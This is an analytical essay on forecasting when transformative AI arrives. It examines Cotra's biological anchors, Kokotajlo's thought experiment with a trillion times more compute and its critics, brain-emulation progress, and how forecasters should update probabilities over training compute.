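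AI training had already been far more efficient than evolution on some tasks. If the two had been equally efficient, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Instead it played StarCraft well, and other networks recognised objects and controlled movement, abilities that evolution had strongly selected for. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn thinks evolutionary search is so inefficient that he would cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

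Reducing 10^41 FLOP to 10^35 would require a millionfold saving. This could come from using a population a thousand times smaller and tests that need a thousandth as many lives to give the same information. Savings of that size are plausible, but evolution's success is not evidence that engineers could achieve them.

### Does biology constrain the answer at all?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects this whole way of estimating. He notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He thinks they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either turns it into thought.

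Yudkowsky recalls that around 2006 somebody calculated that evolution had used about 10^43 operations, though he isn't sure of the exact figure. He recalls thinking at the time that this was a ridiculous overestimate of what AI would need. Repeating evolution appeals to people because it requires no idea of how to design a mind, but any such idea should reduce the computation needed. He is confident that someone who understood the problem well could build a mind as capable as ours with less computation than a brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous amount of work in parallel that a fast chip could do more efficiently in sequence.

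Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are useful for bounding the answer, not for pinpointing it. If a crude method would work with a certain amount of compute, then by the time people can afford that much, they will probably have used either that method or one that needs less compute, which may look nothing like biology. Karnofsky agreed that evolution's total would make a poor median estimate, but thought people could surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He said he would take a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and had reached roughly insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like power levels. He thought something like that had happened with computation.

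Karnofsky's reply works only if the crude method would succeed, which is what he and Yudkowsky really disagree about. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design was a strong contender. If Yudkowsky was right, the three anchors based on brain-sized networks don't bound the compute needed, because the method they describe might fail at any scale. This objection is weaker against the evolution anchor, because evolution did succeed.

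Yudkowsky had good reason to distrust the model's date, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now calls a forecast centred on the 2050s implausible. But he mostly argues that people will find a method that needs less compute than the biological figures suggest, which is a reason to give a higher probability to 10^41 FLOP being enough.

### The probability at 10^41 and at 10^35

Cotra puts 90% on the evolution anchor, or an approach needing less compute, working with 2020 ideas. She could also see someone defending 75%, but not 50% or less. Her distribution implies a slightly more than 80% chance that 10^41 FLOP would be enough. This is lower than 90% because 10^41 is only the middle of the evolution anchor's range, so half of the 10% she gives that anchor lies above it, along with a little of the probability she gives the long-horizon anchor.

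That seems about right, provided that researchers also have suitable environments. Bad luck and the need for detailed surroundings could each add six or seven orders of magnitude to the compute needed, and a better search than natural selection could reduce it by as much. With ten more orders of magnitude of compute, these uncertainties would matter much less, and a probability of 90% or more would be reasonable. Most of the remaining doubt would come from Lin's objection that researchers might not know what to search.

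At 10^35 FLOP, the evolution bound gives very little support for a high probability of transformative AI. Cotra's distribution is near 50% there, but the evolution anchor contributes only about two percentage points, even with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. Almost all the rest comes from anchors that require less compute, mostly those for brain-sized networks. Someone who assigns a 90% probability to transformative AI at 10^35 FLOP therefore has to be confident that training large networks, or some other method people could devise within a few years, would work at a scale nobody has tried.

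## A worked scenario: a trillion times more compute in 2016

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) has that confidence, and in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (OOMs are orders of magnitude) he tries to justify it by describing what people might build. He supposes that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer 10^12 times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind then uses 10^35 FLOP on its StarCraft program instead of 10^23, and ordinary academic projects use about 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^20. He asks what AI projects could build over the next five years, and how likely transformative AI would be to appear by the end of 2020.

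He treats the second question as asking whether the training requirement with 2020 ideas is 10^35 FLOP or less, so that readers can compare their answers with Cotra's 50%. The match is only approximate, because his scenario is easier than Cotra's question in some ways and harder in others. Many groups in it can afford 10^35 FLOP, so they could get a lot wrong and still succeed. But they have only the data that actually existed at the time, and a system finished in 2019 would have about a year to start transforming anything.

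### Five projects

OmegaStar is a game-playing program the size of a human brain. AlphaStar had about 10^8 parameters, a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee. Making it 10^7 times larger gives 10^15 parameters and raises the compute needed for training from 10^23 to 10^30 FLOP, if the larger network needs as much practice as the small one (larger networks usually need less). OmegaStar would then learn all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, with as much practice at each as AlphaStar had at StarCraft. This would take 3×10^34 FLOP, or 30% of the compute budget, though Kokotajlo rounds it down to 10%. The rest would go to predicting missing words and images and chatting with billions of people. He thinks a network this large might learn general skills instead of 30,000 separate ones.

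Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model that has 10^17 parameters and trains on 10^17 tokens, which are small pieces of text, sound or video. Both numbers are several hundred thousand times GPT-3's. The training data includes sound and video because the world has nowhere near that much text. People would then write a library of functions that call the model. A fact-checking function, for example, might split an article into paragraphs, pick out the factual claims, write a web search for each, and compare the results with the claims. An article-writing function could call the fact-checking function, and the model itself could write new functions. Enough of these would add up to a large organisation made of calls to a single model. The organisation would keep notes, make plans and follow a written mission statement. 50,000 such organisations would each run for 10^8 calls, or about three years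 at one call per second. Variants of the best would make up the next round, and the process would continue for 50,000 rounds.

The usual rule is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so training this model would cost

6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6×10^34 FLOP.

That is 60% of the budget, rather than the 10% Kokotajlo allowed. The selection stage involves 2.5×10^17 calls. He counts each call as one token at six FLOP per parameter, for a total of 1.5×10^35 FLOP, which is more than the whole budget. One reader pointed out that running a model takes only two FLOP per parameter, because the other four are for correcting it during training. At that rate, selection takes 5×10^34 FLOP and the two stages together take 1.1×10^35, which is close enough to the budget.

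More seriously, the same reader noticed that a useful call produces more than one token, perhaps as many as 1,000. At 1,000 tokens per call, selection would take 5×10^37 FLOP, or 500 times the budget. To fit it into the 4×10^34 FLOP left after training, the project would have to shrink to about 1,400 organisations and 1,400 rounds. Kokotajlo also gives the organisations an internet connection, but 1,400 rounds in five years would leave about a millisecond per call. Most websites take longer than that to respond, so the organisations would have to practise mainly on a stored copy of the web.

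Crystal Nights, named after a short story, is simulated evolution. Programmers build a planet-sized virtual world, with better physics than any video game, and fill it with simple creatures whose genomes mix when they mate. By Cotra's estimate, the project has to be a million times more efficient than evolution to fit the compute budget. Kokotajlo thinks this may be possible because evolution is "pretty dumb". He would also use only a small part of the budget on tiny brains, which account for nearly all of Cotra's total. This would work only if the designers can get past the worm stage quickly.

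Skunkworks applies the compute to engineering. An evolutionary search program designed antennas for NASA's ST5 spacecraft by varying a design, simulating it and keeping the best versions. A pair of conventional antennas from a contractor was 38% efficient and a pair of evolved ones 93%, and the evolved design took three person-months of work instead of five. Antennas are an easy case because physicists know the equations exactly. Kokotajlo imagines simulations that use a million times more computation, with 1,000 variants of each design over 1,000 generations, which multiplies the work by another million. In a typical fluid simulation, a million times more computation makes the grid only about 32 times finer, because halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions also means halving the time step, which multiplies the work by 16. An aerospace engineer who read the essay added that the main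 obstacle in that field is often a lack of good experimental data, for example on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity.

Neuromorph, the last project, simulates brains. A standard detailed model of a neuron, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, takes about 1.2 million FLOP per simulated second, so a whole human brain takes about 10^17. Researchers would scan somebody's brain as well as they could, fill in everything the scan missed with random but biologically plausible details, and run the result for a simulated year. Kokotajlo expects mostly gibberish at first. But one such year costs no more than 10^25 FLOP, so the budget covers 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations, with the researchers adjusting the wiring and the rules of learning as they go. He doesn't expect the result to resemble the person in the scanner. It only has to be competent. (A year is a short test, given that human babies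 can say hardly anything at the end of theirs.)

### From 99% to 80%

Kokotajlo thinks that if all this were happening at once, each of the five would probably produce something transformative within five years. His inside view, based only on the arguments as he sees them, is 99%. He lowers this to 90% to allow for things he has not thought of and for the opinions of people who disagree. The only way he could see it failing was if intelligence needed a special structure so rare that even Crystal Nights would not find it.

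Most readers who answered the poll in his essay agreed with him, which surprised him. He had expected many answers of 50% and quite a few of 10% or 20%. After talking to some people who gave lower numbers, he wrote down how a trillion times more compute might not be enough.

- The steady improvement of larger models might stop for some reason nobody yet understands. He gave this a 20% chance, and an 80% chance that Amp(GPT-7) would fail if it happened. OmegaStar would probably fail too. That makes a chance of about 15% that both fail, and he put a separate 30% on the failure of all the other projects. Multiplying the two gives about 5%. He said someone could fairly easily persuade him to raise the 15% to 40%, which would make the product 12%.
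- Cotra might be right that learning to do long tasks takes practice at long tasks, so that 10^35 FLOP would buy impressive chatbots and nothing transformative. He gave this 10%.
- Something else might go wrong, including a shortage of data. He gave this 5%.

The chance of escaping all three is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%, and he settled on 80%. Some people told him they would also say 80%, but that everything turns out harder than it looks, so the real answer was nearer 50%. He disagreed because he thought the wish to sound respectable lowers people's estimates more than underestimating difficulty raises them.

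He and Cotra disagree most about the second item. Brain-sized networks with medium or long effective horizons account for about half of the probability she puts above 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo thinks that a model which has learned to predict text very well could handle a year of running a company as a long chain of short tasks, with notes to itself in between. He says his scenario would fail on this ground only if the need for long practice applied to the organisations in Amp(GPT-7), to simulated evolution and to everything else, as an "Iron Law of Learning". This requirement seems too strong, because the scenario would also fail if the law held just for the two or three projects that had a good chance in the first place.

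### Inputs and outcomes

The blogger nostalgebraist reviewed the essay and liked its question more than its answers. Forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much compute it needs, which assumes that building it would be a sensible use of that compute. Starting with a fixed amount of compute and asking what one could do with it avoids that assumption. But in nostalgebraist's view, the five examples explain in detail how somebody would use 10^35 FLOP and leave the reader to assume that the results would be amazing.

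Skunkworks is the clearest case. It uses six orders of magnitude of the extra compute for more detailed simulation and six for search, and the description gives no further detail. Kokotajlo says he isn't sure it would be a big deal, though he mentions nanotechnology and weapons of mass destruction as possibilities.

For Amp(GPT-7), nostalgebraist proposed trying the same thing with GPT-3, a test that anyone could have run at the time. Training GPT-3 took 3.14×10^23 FLOP. Suppose a laboratory used that much compute again to select organisations built from GPT-3, each running for a day instead of three years.

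1. GPT-3 has 1.75×10^11 parameters, so at Kokotajlo's six FLOP per parameter, one token costs about 10^12 FLOP.
2. The budget therefore buys about 3×10^11 tokens.
3. A day at one token per second is 86,400 tokens, so the budget covers about 3.5 million runs.
4. That is enough for some 1,900 organisations over 1,900 rounds.

nostalgebraist's figure is about 1,600 organisations over 1,600 rounds, with a "day" of 10,000 calls. A day has 86,400 seconds, and the longer run is the one that fits the budget. With two FLOP per parameter and 1,000 tokens per call, the budget covers only about 100 organisations over 100 rounds.

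OpenAI thought GPT-3 was worth training, but nobody had thought it worthwhile to run 1,900 rounds with the model. If the reason is that 1,900 rounds are too few, nostalgebraist asks what they are too few for. Without some idea of what 1,900 rounds would achieve with GPT-3, we cannot tell whether 50,000 rounds with GPT-7 would be plenty or far too few, however impressive the number sounds.

Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He said he had mainly wanted to draw attention to the disagreement that mattered most for forecasts, and that he could have argued for the outcomes at more length. AlphaStar was already superhuman at StarCraft, he said, so OmegaStar should be superhuman at games in general. (AlphaStar in fact outranked 99.8% of human players, so it was not quite superhuman.) He also argued that Amp(GPT-7) would combine the flexibility of a language model with the strengths of ordinary software.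 He had left these arguments out partly because he lacked space and was uneasy about publishing persuasive designs for powerful AI. He had hoped critics would pick a design and explain why it would fail.

A better reply to the GPT-3 test is that even small error rates make success at long tasks very unlikely. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a task of 1,000 steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts, which leaves almost no successes to select from. At 99.99% it succeeds nine times in ten. So a scheme could be useless with GPT-3 and work well with a much better model, and that nobody bothered with it in 2020 is only weak evidence against it. But whether it would work then depends on how much more reliable the larger model would be. Extrapolating from earlier models, Kokotajlo expects GPT-7's prediction error to be about a quarter of GPT-3's, where GPT-3's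 was about half that of GPT-1, the first in the series. But nobody knew how to convert that reduction into a rate of success at running a company.

### The three-dollar worm

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Neuromorph. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists mapped their connections decades ago. Simulating the neurons for a day at 1.2 million FLOP per neuron per second takes about 3×10^13 FLOP. A search over 100 generations of 100 worms would take 3×10^17 FLOP, which cost about $3 in 2021. Shah asked why, if the method has a good chance of producing something as capable as a person, nobody has used it to produce something as capable as a worm.

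Kokotajlo gave three answers. First, the people who simulate worms want to understand real ones, so a simulation that only moved like a worm would teach them little, whereas Neuromorph is not an attempt to copy an animal. Second, he suspected that nobody had tried a massive search. Third, worms may be harder to simulate than people, per neuron. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes could specify each neuron individually. The worm's genome holds about 80,000 bytes per neuron, while the human genome holds less than a hundredth of a byte per neuron, so human genes can only set general rules and the rest must be learned.

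Shah thought the last point might be true but didn't find it very persuasive. If worms were 100 times harder, he said, the search would still cost only $300. He expected the real trouble to come from the many details that a brain simulation leaves unspecified. Guessing at them would produce gibberish, and searching over all the possibilities would soon use up even a very large amount of compute. He could not say in advance which details would cause the problem, and he thought nobody could find out without trying. Kokotajlo replied that neural networks tend to work even when their designers get things wrong, so he expected something at least as good as an ordinary artificial network of the same size. He rated Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed, at somewhat over 50%, and said that Shah's objections were lowering his estimate.

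Simulated worms had already moved. Shlizerman and Kim (2019), in *Dynamic Worm*, connected a model of 279 of the worm's neurons to simulated muscles and a body, and produced typical worm movements by stimulating particular neurons. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* (2023) describes a more detailed model, with all 302 neurons and 6,702 synapses. The model was tested on four scenarios, including crawling forwards with and without certain neurons. It had no body, so a scenario counted as a success if most of the neurons that biologists associate with that behaviour became strongly active. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, describes a later model that connects the worm's brain, body and surroundings in a loop.

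None of these is a complete worm. *The OpenWorm Project* aims for simulated behaviour that is statistically indistinguishable from recordings of real worms. OpenWorm's design document *DD002* sets the more modest target of matching the speed and shape of real crawling to within 15%.

Simulations of fly brains have come further, because biologists now have complete wiring diagrams of those brains. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a 2024 model that is about as crude as a brain simulation could be. All its neurons have identical properties, and the strength of each connection is its number of synapses times a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), models of this kind correctly predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. That is some support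 for Kokotajlo's view that sloppy copies of brains can work.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simulation of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. The simulation cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). A newer model from the Janelia research campus links the fly's wiring diagram to all 96 of its leg muscles. When this simulated fly turns, some of its neurons show activity patterns like those in living flies, according to a news report from a neuroscience conference (许, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, 2026).

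Many of the more entertaining demonstrations prove less. Mineault examined the simulated flies that people had set to playing video games in September 2026, and found that most of those with code he could check did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one track and made little use of what it saw. In other cases a separate trained network produced the behavior. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, show how much such a network can do. They attached a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked very realistically, although a worm's brain is not wired to control legs.

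The sphinx is a warning to neuroscientists. Kokotajlo could almost take it as encouragement, since he wants a system that works and doesn't care whether it is faithful to biology. But if a trained network can compensate for the wrong brain, the scan contributes very little, and Neuromorph is another way of training a large artificial network.

The work on flies and worms also hasn't tested learning, the part of Neuromorph that matters most. A randomly completed human brain would start out producing gibberish and have to learn to become competent, but the simulated fly that walks cannot learn at all. Mineault notes that wiring determines most of what a fly does, while a mammal's cortex depends much more on learning. Success with flies is therefore a poor guide to human brains, and failure with worms may be too.

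These small animals provide a rare case in which researchers already have about as much compute as they could want. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one graphics chip can simulate an entire insect nervous system. For mammals, they say, memory and the links between chips are tighter limits than arithmetic. The Compute Fairy would remove those limits too, but not the one they consider more fundamental, which is data. A wiring diagram omits most of the chemistry, and passive recordings of a brain's activity often fit many different settings of the model. The largest synapse-level map of a human brain covers about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. This is roughly what Shah predicted. However, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and most of them want fidelity, so the careless search that Kokotajlo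 proposed has had little attention.

### How much do five routes add?

Much of the essay's force comes from the number of projects. If each had an even chance and they were independent, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. But some problems would sink all of them together. Write s for the probability of such a problem, and f for the probability that any one project fails for reasons of its own. The chance that at least one of n projects succeeds is then

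(1 − s) × (1 − f^n).

With s at 20% and f at 50%, one project gives a 40% chance, two give 60%, three give 70%, and all five give about 78%. A hundred projects would give 80%. After the first three, knowing s is far more useful than thinking of another project.

Four of the five projects finish in the same way, by making many variants, testing them and keeping the best. Each test yields very little information, so all four suffer if selection turns out to be too slow. In Amp(GPT-7), three simulated years of work by a whole organisation produce one grade, whereas the model gets a correction for every token it reads in training. The four also need somebody to define success. Games usually come with a score and antennas with a specification, but no one has a score for good research, and a trillion times more compute does not help to write one. Long horizons threaten OmegaStar, Amp(GPT-7) and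 Neuromorph.

Skunkworks avoids several of these problems, since engineers can often state what they want and the search returns results quickly. But it is also the project least likely to transform the economy if it works. Crystal Nights doesn't rely on present training methods, but it needs a millionfold improvement on evolution and a suitable virtual world, and nobody knows how to get either. So I count the five projects as about two routes. One is training very large networks, which covers OmegaStar, most of Amp(GPT-7) and probably Neuromorph. The other is searching for something new by selection.

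Kokotajlo's revised figures already reflect this, whether or not he intended it. Failures specific to individual projects lower his estimate by only about 5 percentage points. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the 10% he assigns to long horizons and the 5% he assigns to everything else, which apply to all five projects at once. If Cotra's account of horizons has a 40% chance of being right and nothing else changes, the estimate is about 54%.

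An AI researcher who commented on the essay suggested searching for better learning methods as a sixth use of the compute. Programs that learn their own features have replaced programs whose features people designed by hand, and learned learning methods might similarly replace today's hand-designed ones. This project is less exposed to the common problems, because if existing methods handle long tasks badly, researchers could look for one that handles them well. The compute would be enough for a trillion experiments the size of AlphaStar, and people could guide the search by choosing which ideas to try. This is probably the best reason to give a higher answer than Cotra's. But it also stretches the assumption that ideas stay as they were in 2020, since the purpose of the search is to find new ones.

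## From "enough at 10^35 FLOP" to a date

Nobody is about to use 10^35 FLOP on a training run. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for the language model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26, more than eight orders of magnitude less. In 2021, Kokotajlo thought that more compute and better methods might together soon raise effective compute by about six orders of magnitude, from AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP to 10^29, still far short of 10^35. He argues instead that if 10^35 FLOP would very probably be enough, the training requirement is probably somewhere below that, and it may be low enough to reach soon.

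### How a higher answer moves the median

Cotra's distribution gives about a 50% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough. Suppose a forecaster raises this to 80% by multiplying every probability below 10^35 by 1.6. The new median is the amount of compute at which Cotra's cumulative probability reaches 31% (50% divided by 1.6), or roughly 10^33 FLOP. Kokotajlo calculated that this would move the median date from around 2050 to the late 2030s.

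A rough check gives a slightly smaller change. Lowering the median requirement from 10^35 to 10^33 FLOP brings the date forward by the time effective compute takes to grow a hundredfold. Once spending reaches the ceiling in Cotra's model, nearly all of that growth comes from cheaper chips and better methods. If each halves the cost of effective compute every two and a half years, hundredfold growth takes about eight years. So "about ten years earlier" is a fair summary, other things equal.

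Other things may not be equal. Kokotajlo points out that someone could put all 30 extra percentage points between 10^32 and 10^35 FLOP without changing the chance that 10^29 is enough. He thinks this would be strange, and compares it to guessing how much steel a new local bridge will need. A person who knows little about bridges might guess anything from a hundred tons to a billion. If they then learn that the world's longest bridge took 450,000 tons, they can rule out the highest guesses, and they should consider all the lower guesses more likely, not just those slightly below 450,000.

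### A trillion dollars or a million

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret reviewed Kokotajlo's essay in 2021, as part of an attempt to bring something like peer review to alignment research published online. All three found the five projects worrying and broadly accepted that they might well work. But they thought the argument depended on getting twelve orders of magnitude more computing power soon. They objected that this would take several hardware breakthroughs, and that bandwidth grows much more slowly than computing speed. Kokotajlo replied that his argument did not assume the increase would come soon.

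Shimi accepted the correction but thought a version of the problem remained. Shimi asked why a plan for making a product with 10^12 dollars should make anyone more confident of making it with 10^6. If the plan also works with 10^6 dollars, its author should have described that version, and if it doesn't, it is no evidence about whether 10^6 is enough. A reader who had doubted that scaled-up versions of existing methods could ever work might now expect them to work, but only with more computing power than anyone can afford for decades. That reader would expect some other approach to produce transformative AI first, and so would have no reason to predict an earlier date.

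The figures in the essay partly support Shimi. OmegaStar's brain-sized network would need about 10^30 FLOP to learn a single game, so 10^29 FLOP would not be enough for one, let alone 30,000. Kokotajlo conceded that his numbers for simulated evolution are evidence against a version with a millionth of the compute, and that readers might suspect he chose twelve orders of magnitude because six wouldn't be enough. He said he could have made much the same case with six, though not with three, and that he chose twelve partly to make the essay look less like a set of instructions.

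But the comparison with dollars leaves out that a workable plan costing 10^12 dollars is news to anyone who thought the product might cost more than that or be impossible. They have to move probability from those possibilities to others. Shimi agreed, so the remaining disagreement was about where the probability should go.

### Two coins

By default, Kokotajlo would divide the probability of the eliminated hypotheses among the surviving ones in proportion to their current probabilities, so that each grows by the same factor. Collman gave an example in which that is wrong. You toss two fair coins and score 1 if the first lands heads, 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails. These scores have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%.

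Now somebody looks at the second coin and reports heads, which rules out a score of 3. Scores of 1 and 2 then have a 50% chance each, because the second coin's result doesn't change the chance that the first landed heads. All of the 25% that was on a score of 3 therefore goes to a score of 2. Sharing it in proportion would wrongly give 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2.

Kokotajlo noticed that sharing in proportion still works if we apply it to the four ways the coins can land. The report of heads rules out both two tails and heads followed by tails, which was half the chance of scoring 1. The two remaining cases are equally likely. So evidence can leave a hypothesis possible while removing some of the ways it could have been true. For AI, we need to know whether evidence about 10^35 FLOP does this to the hypothesis that 10^29 would be enough.

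### An example with numbers

Take a forecaster who gives a 20% chance that the requirement is below 10^29 FLOP, 30% that it is between 10^29 and 10^35, and 50% that it is higher. After reading about the five projects, the forecaster cuts the 50% to 10%, and has to move 40 percentage points to the two lower ranges. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each range is proportional to

old probability × probability of seeing this evidence if the requirement were in that range.

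If the evidence is equally probable in the two lower ranges, their probabilities stay in the ratio 2 to 3, and the 90% splits into 36% and 54%. At the other extreme Collman had in mind, the lowest range stays at 20% and the middle one rises to 70%. That happens only if the evidence is 2.3 times as probable when the requirement is in the middle range as when it is in the lowest.

Which is right depends on why the forecaster started with 20%. Perhaps the only reason was that training ever larger networks might work, and might need little compute. Then both lower ranges belong to a single hypothesis, that scaling works by 10^35 FLOP, and the requirement falls in the lowest range in two-fifths of the cases where it does. Evidence that raises the probability of this hypothesis from 50% to 90% raises the probability of the lowest range to two-fifths of 90%, or 36%.

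Or perhaps the whole 20% came from a possible shortcut, some surprising combination of existing techniques that needs little compute. Brute scaling then matters only if there is no shortcut, which has a probability of 80%. In that case, it starts with a 37.5% chance of working by 10^35 FLOP. Evidence about brute scaling raises that chance to 87.5% and leaves the shortcut at 20%, so the probability of the middle range becomes 80% × 87.5% = 70%. This has the same structure as Collman's game, with the shortcut as the first coin and brute scaling as the second.

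Most people's reasons are probably a mixture.

| Source of the original 20% | Below 10^29 | 10^29 to 10^35 | Above 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| All from scaling | 36% | 54% | 10% |
| Half scaling, half shortcut | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| One-fifth scaling, four-fifths shortcut | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| All from a shortcut | 20% | 70% | 10% |

Collman guessed offhand that surprising effects accounted for four-fifths of his own probability for very low requirements, though he was thinking of four orders of magnitude, not six. He claimed only that the right answer lies between no change and a proportional increase, and said he didn't know where.

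Kokotajlo wondered whether the shortcut meant getting new ideas soon. New ideas would not count here, because F holds ideas at their 2020 level and new ones enter the forecast separately, through A. Collman replied that no new idea was necessary, because larger systems might learn more efficiently, so that the compute they need rises much more slowly than simple extrapolation suggests. A shortcut of this kind is scaling that goes unusually well, so evidence that large networks pick up general skills should make it more likely too. That is a reason to move some way towards the proportional answer.

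Kokotajlo thought the increase should be more than proportional. The argument that 10^35 FLOP would be enough is nearly as strong for 10^34 and only a little weaker for 10^33, so anyone it convinces should also give less probability to requirements just under 10^35. If the evidence is a fifth less probable in the middle range than in the lowest, the forecaster gets 41% and 49%. Collman accepted that the argument extends downwards, but expected many people to move the probability to requirements five to eight orders of magnitude above 10^23, not to the very lowest.

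About 30% seems reasonable for the forecaster in the example, up from 20%. This increase is much smaller than the one at 10^35 FLOP, where the probability rose from 50% to 90%.

### Peaked distributions

Kokotajlo had another argument, which doesn't depend on how anyone updates. Someone who thinks 10^35 FLOP is 80% likely to be enough, but 10^29 only 20% likely, has to spread the 60% difference over the six orders of magnitude between them. That averages 10% each and leaves 20% for everything above. He drew the least peaked distribution he could, starting with 1%, 2% and 3% for the first three orders of magnitude and reserving only 2% for the possibility that even repeating evolution would fail. It still climbed towards 10^35 FLOP and then fell steeply. Anyone who held this view would have to believe that transformative AI was much more likely to require 10^34 FLOP than 10^36, and Kokotajlo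 thought nobody knew enough about AI to be so sure.

Shimi thought a steep fall could make sense, because if a trillion times more compute were not enough, something would have to be fundamentally wrong with the approach, and another factor of ten would be unlikely to fix it. This could justify a low probability just above 10^35 FLOP, but not a high one just below. It would also be quite a coincidence for the fall to come at exactly that amount, which Kokotajlo took from the middle of Cotra's distribution. A better defence of a peak is that one of Cotra's anchors, the brain-sized network with a medium horizon, has its median at 3×10^34 FLOP, so somebody confident in that anchor would have reason to expect a requirement near there. But the horizon alone could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so the peak should be fairly broad.

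The argument only sets a low minimum for the probability that 10^29 FLOP would be enough. Kokotajlo suggested that someone who gives 80% by 10^35 FLOP should give at least 50% by 10^32 and perhaps 25% by 10^29. Even these figures put an average of 10% on each of the last three orders of magnitude before 10^35, so they are only slightly less peaked than the distribution he rejects. He thought the requirement was about as likely to fall in the six orders of magnitude below 10^29 as in the six above it, which would mean 40% by 10^29. He needs evidence about what smaller training runs could do to get from 25% to 40%.

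### Carlsmith's figures

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, tried the exercise after Kokotajlo reviewed his report on the dangers of power-seeking AI. He was forecasting highly capable systems that make plans and understand their situation, which is not quite the same as transformative AI, and he said he was making up the numbers as he went along. He gave a 35% chance that scaling up models trained on text and other media would be enough by 10^35 FLOP. If it wasn't, he gave a 40% chance that training a brain-sized network on thousands of games, perhaps with some evolution-like selection, would work, which adds 26 percentage points. If that failed, he gave a 10% chance that something else would work, which adds 4 points and brings the total to 65%. For 10^29 FLOP he gave 25%.

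Carlsmith suspected that the essay was persuasive partly because a trillion sounds impressive. Kokotajlo replied that a trillion didn't feel like a lot to him, or like anything at all, which was why he had described the projects.

Carlsmith and Kokotajlo came closer to agreeing on the shape of the distribution. Carlsmith first took Kokotajlo to mean that anyone's probability at six orders of magnitude more compute (10^29 FLOP) must be at least half their probability at twelve (10^35 FLOP), which seemed to require all twelve to be about equally likely. After Kokotajlo explained his drawings, Carlsmith accepted something close to this for a person who gives 80% at 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo agreed that a person with a lower figure could put relatively little on the first six. Carlsmith himself puts about 7% on each order of magnitude between 10^29 and 10^35 and 35% above that range, so his distribution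 has no sharp peak.

They also both expected language models to keep improving along existing trends for at least the next few orders of magnitude. But they disagreed about what this would mean in practice, since a model could predict text as well as a person does and still be unable to carry out plans in the world.

To get a probability for 2030, Carlsmith granted Kokotajlo's assumptions about how much compute would be available by then. He then took 5 percentage points off his 25% for the engineering, fundraising, data collection and other slow work that a giant training run requires. This left about 20%, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. Kokotajlo thought the difference hardly mattered for deciding what to do, but Carlsmith thought it might matter a good deal.

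Kokotajlo later worked out another date from Carlsmith's figures, which imply a median requirement of 3×10^33 FLOP, about ten orders of magnitude above GPT-3. He entered this in the online version of Davidson's model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, and concluded that Carlsmith's figures roughly implied an even chance of a "singularity" by 2033. Much of that result comes from the model's assumptions about growth, not from Carlsmith's statements about 10^35 FLOP.

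### How fast effective compute grows

We can't turn an estimate of the compute transformative AI requires into a date unless we also know how fast effective compute is growing. Kokotajlo points out that a forecaster in 2010 who knew that twelve more orders of magnitude had an 80% chance of being enough still would not have expected transformative AI soon, because compute was growing by only one or two orders of magnitude per decade.

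Growth since 2020 has been far quicker. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, a factor of 3.6 a year, with a measured factor of 10.7. At the expected rate, six orders of magnitude would take about eleven years. At the measured rate they take just under six. Grok 4, which came out in 2025, fits the faster rate. If methods improved threefold each year from 2020, they were about 240 times better by then, so its 5×10^26 FLOP were worth about 10^29 with 2020 methods. The amount that Kokotajlo and Carlsmith had discussed as a possibility for 2030 had arrived about five years early. (This assumes that better methods reduce the requirement for transformative AI as much as they reduce the cost of the tasks researchers measure, which Cotra doubted.)

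The dispute about updating now matters much less. The world economy has not started doubling every two and a half years, although deployment takes time and existing models may yet have large effects. Suppose that 10^29 FLOP was not enough, and ignore everything else we have learned since 2020. A forecaster who had moved to 36%, 54% and 10% drops the 36% assigned to 10^29 FLOP or less, and now gives an 84% chance that the requirement is in the next six orders of magnitude. One who had moved to 20%, 70% and 10% gives 88%. A third, who was never convinced and still had 20%, 30% and 50%, gives 38%. How the first two divided the 40 percentage points they moved now matters far less than whether they were right to move them.

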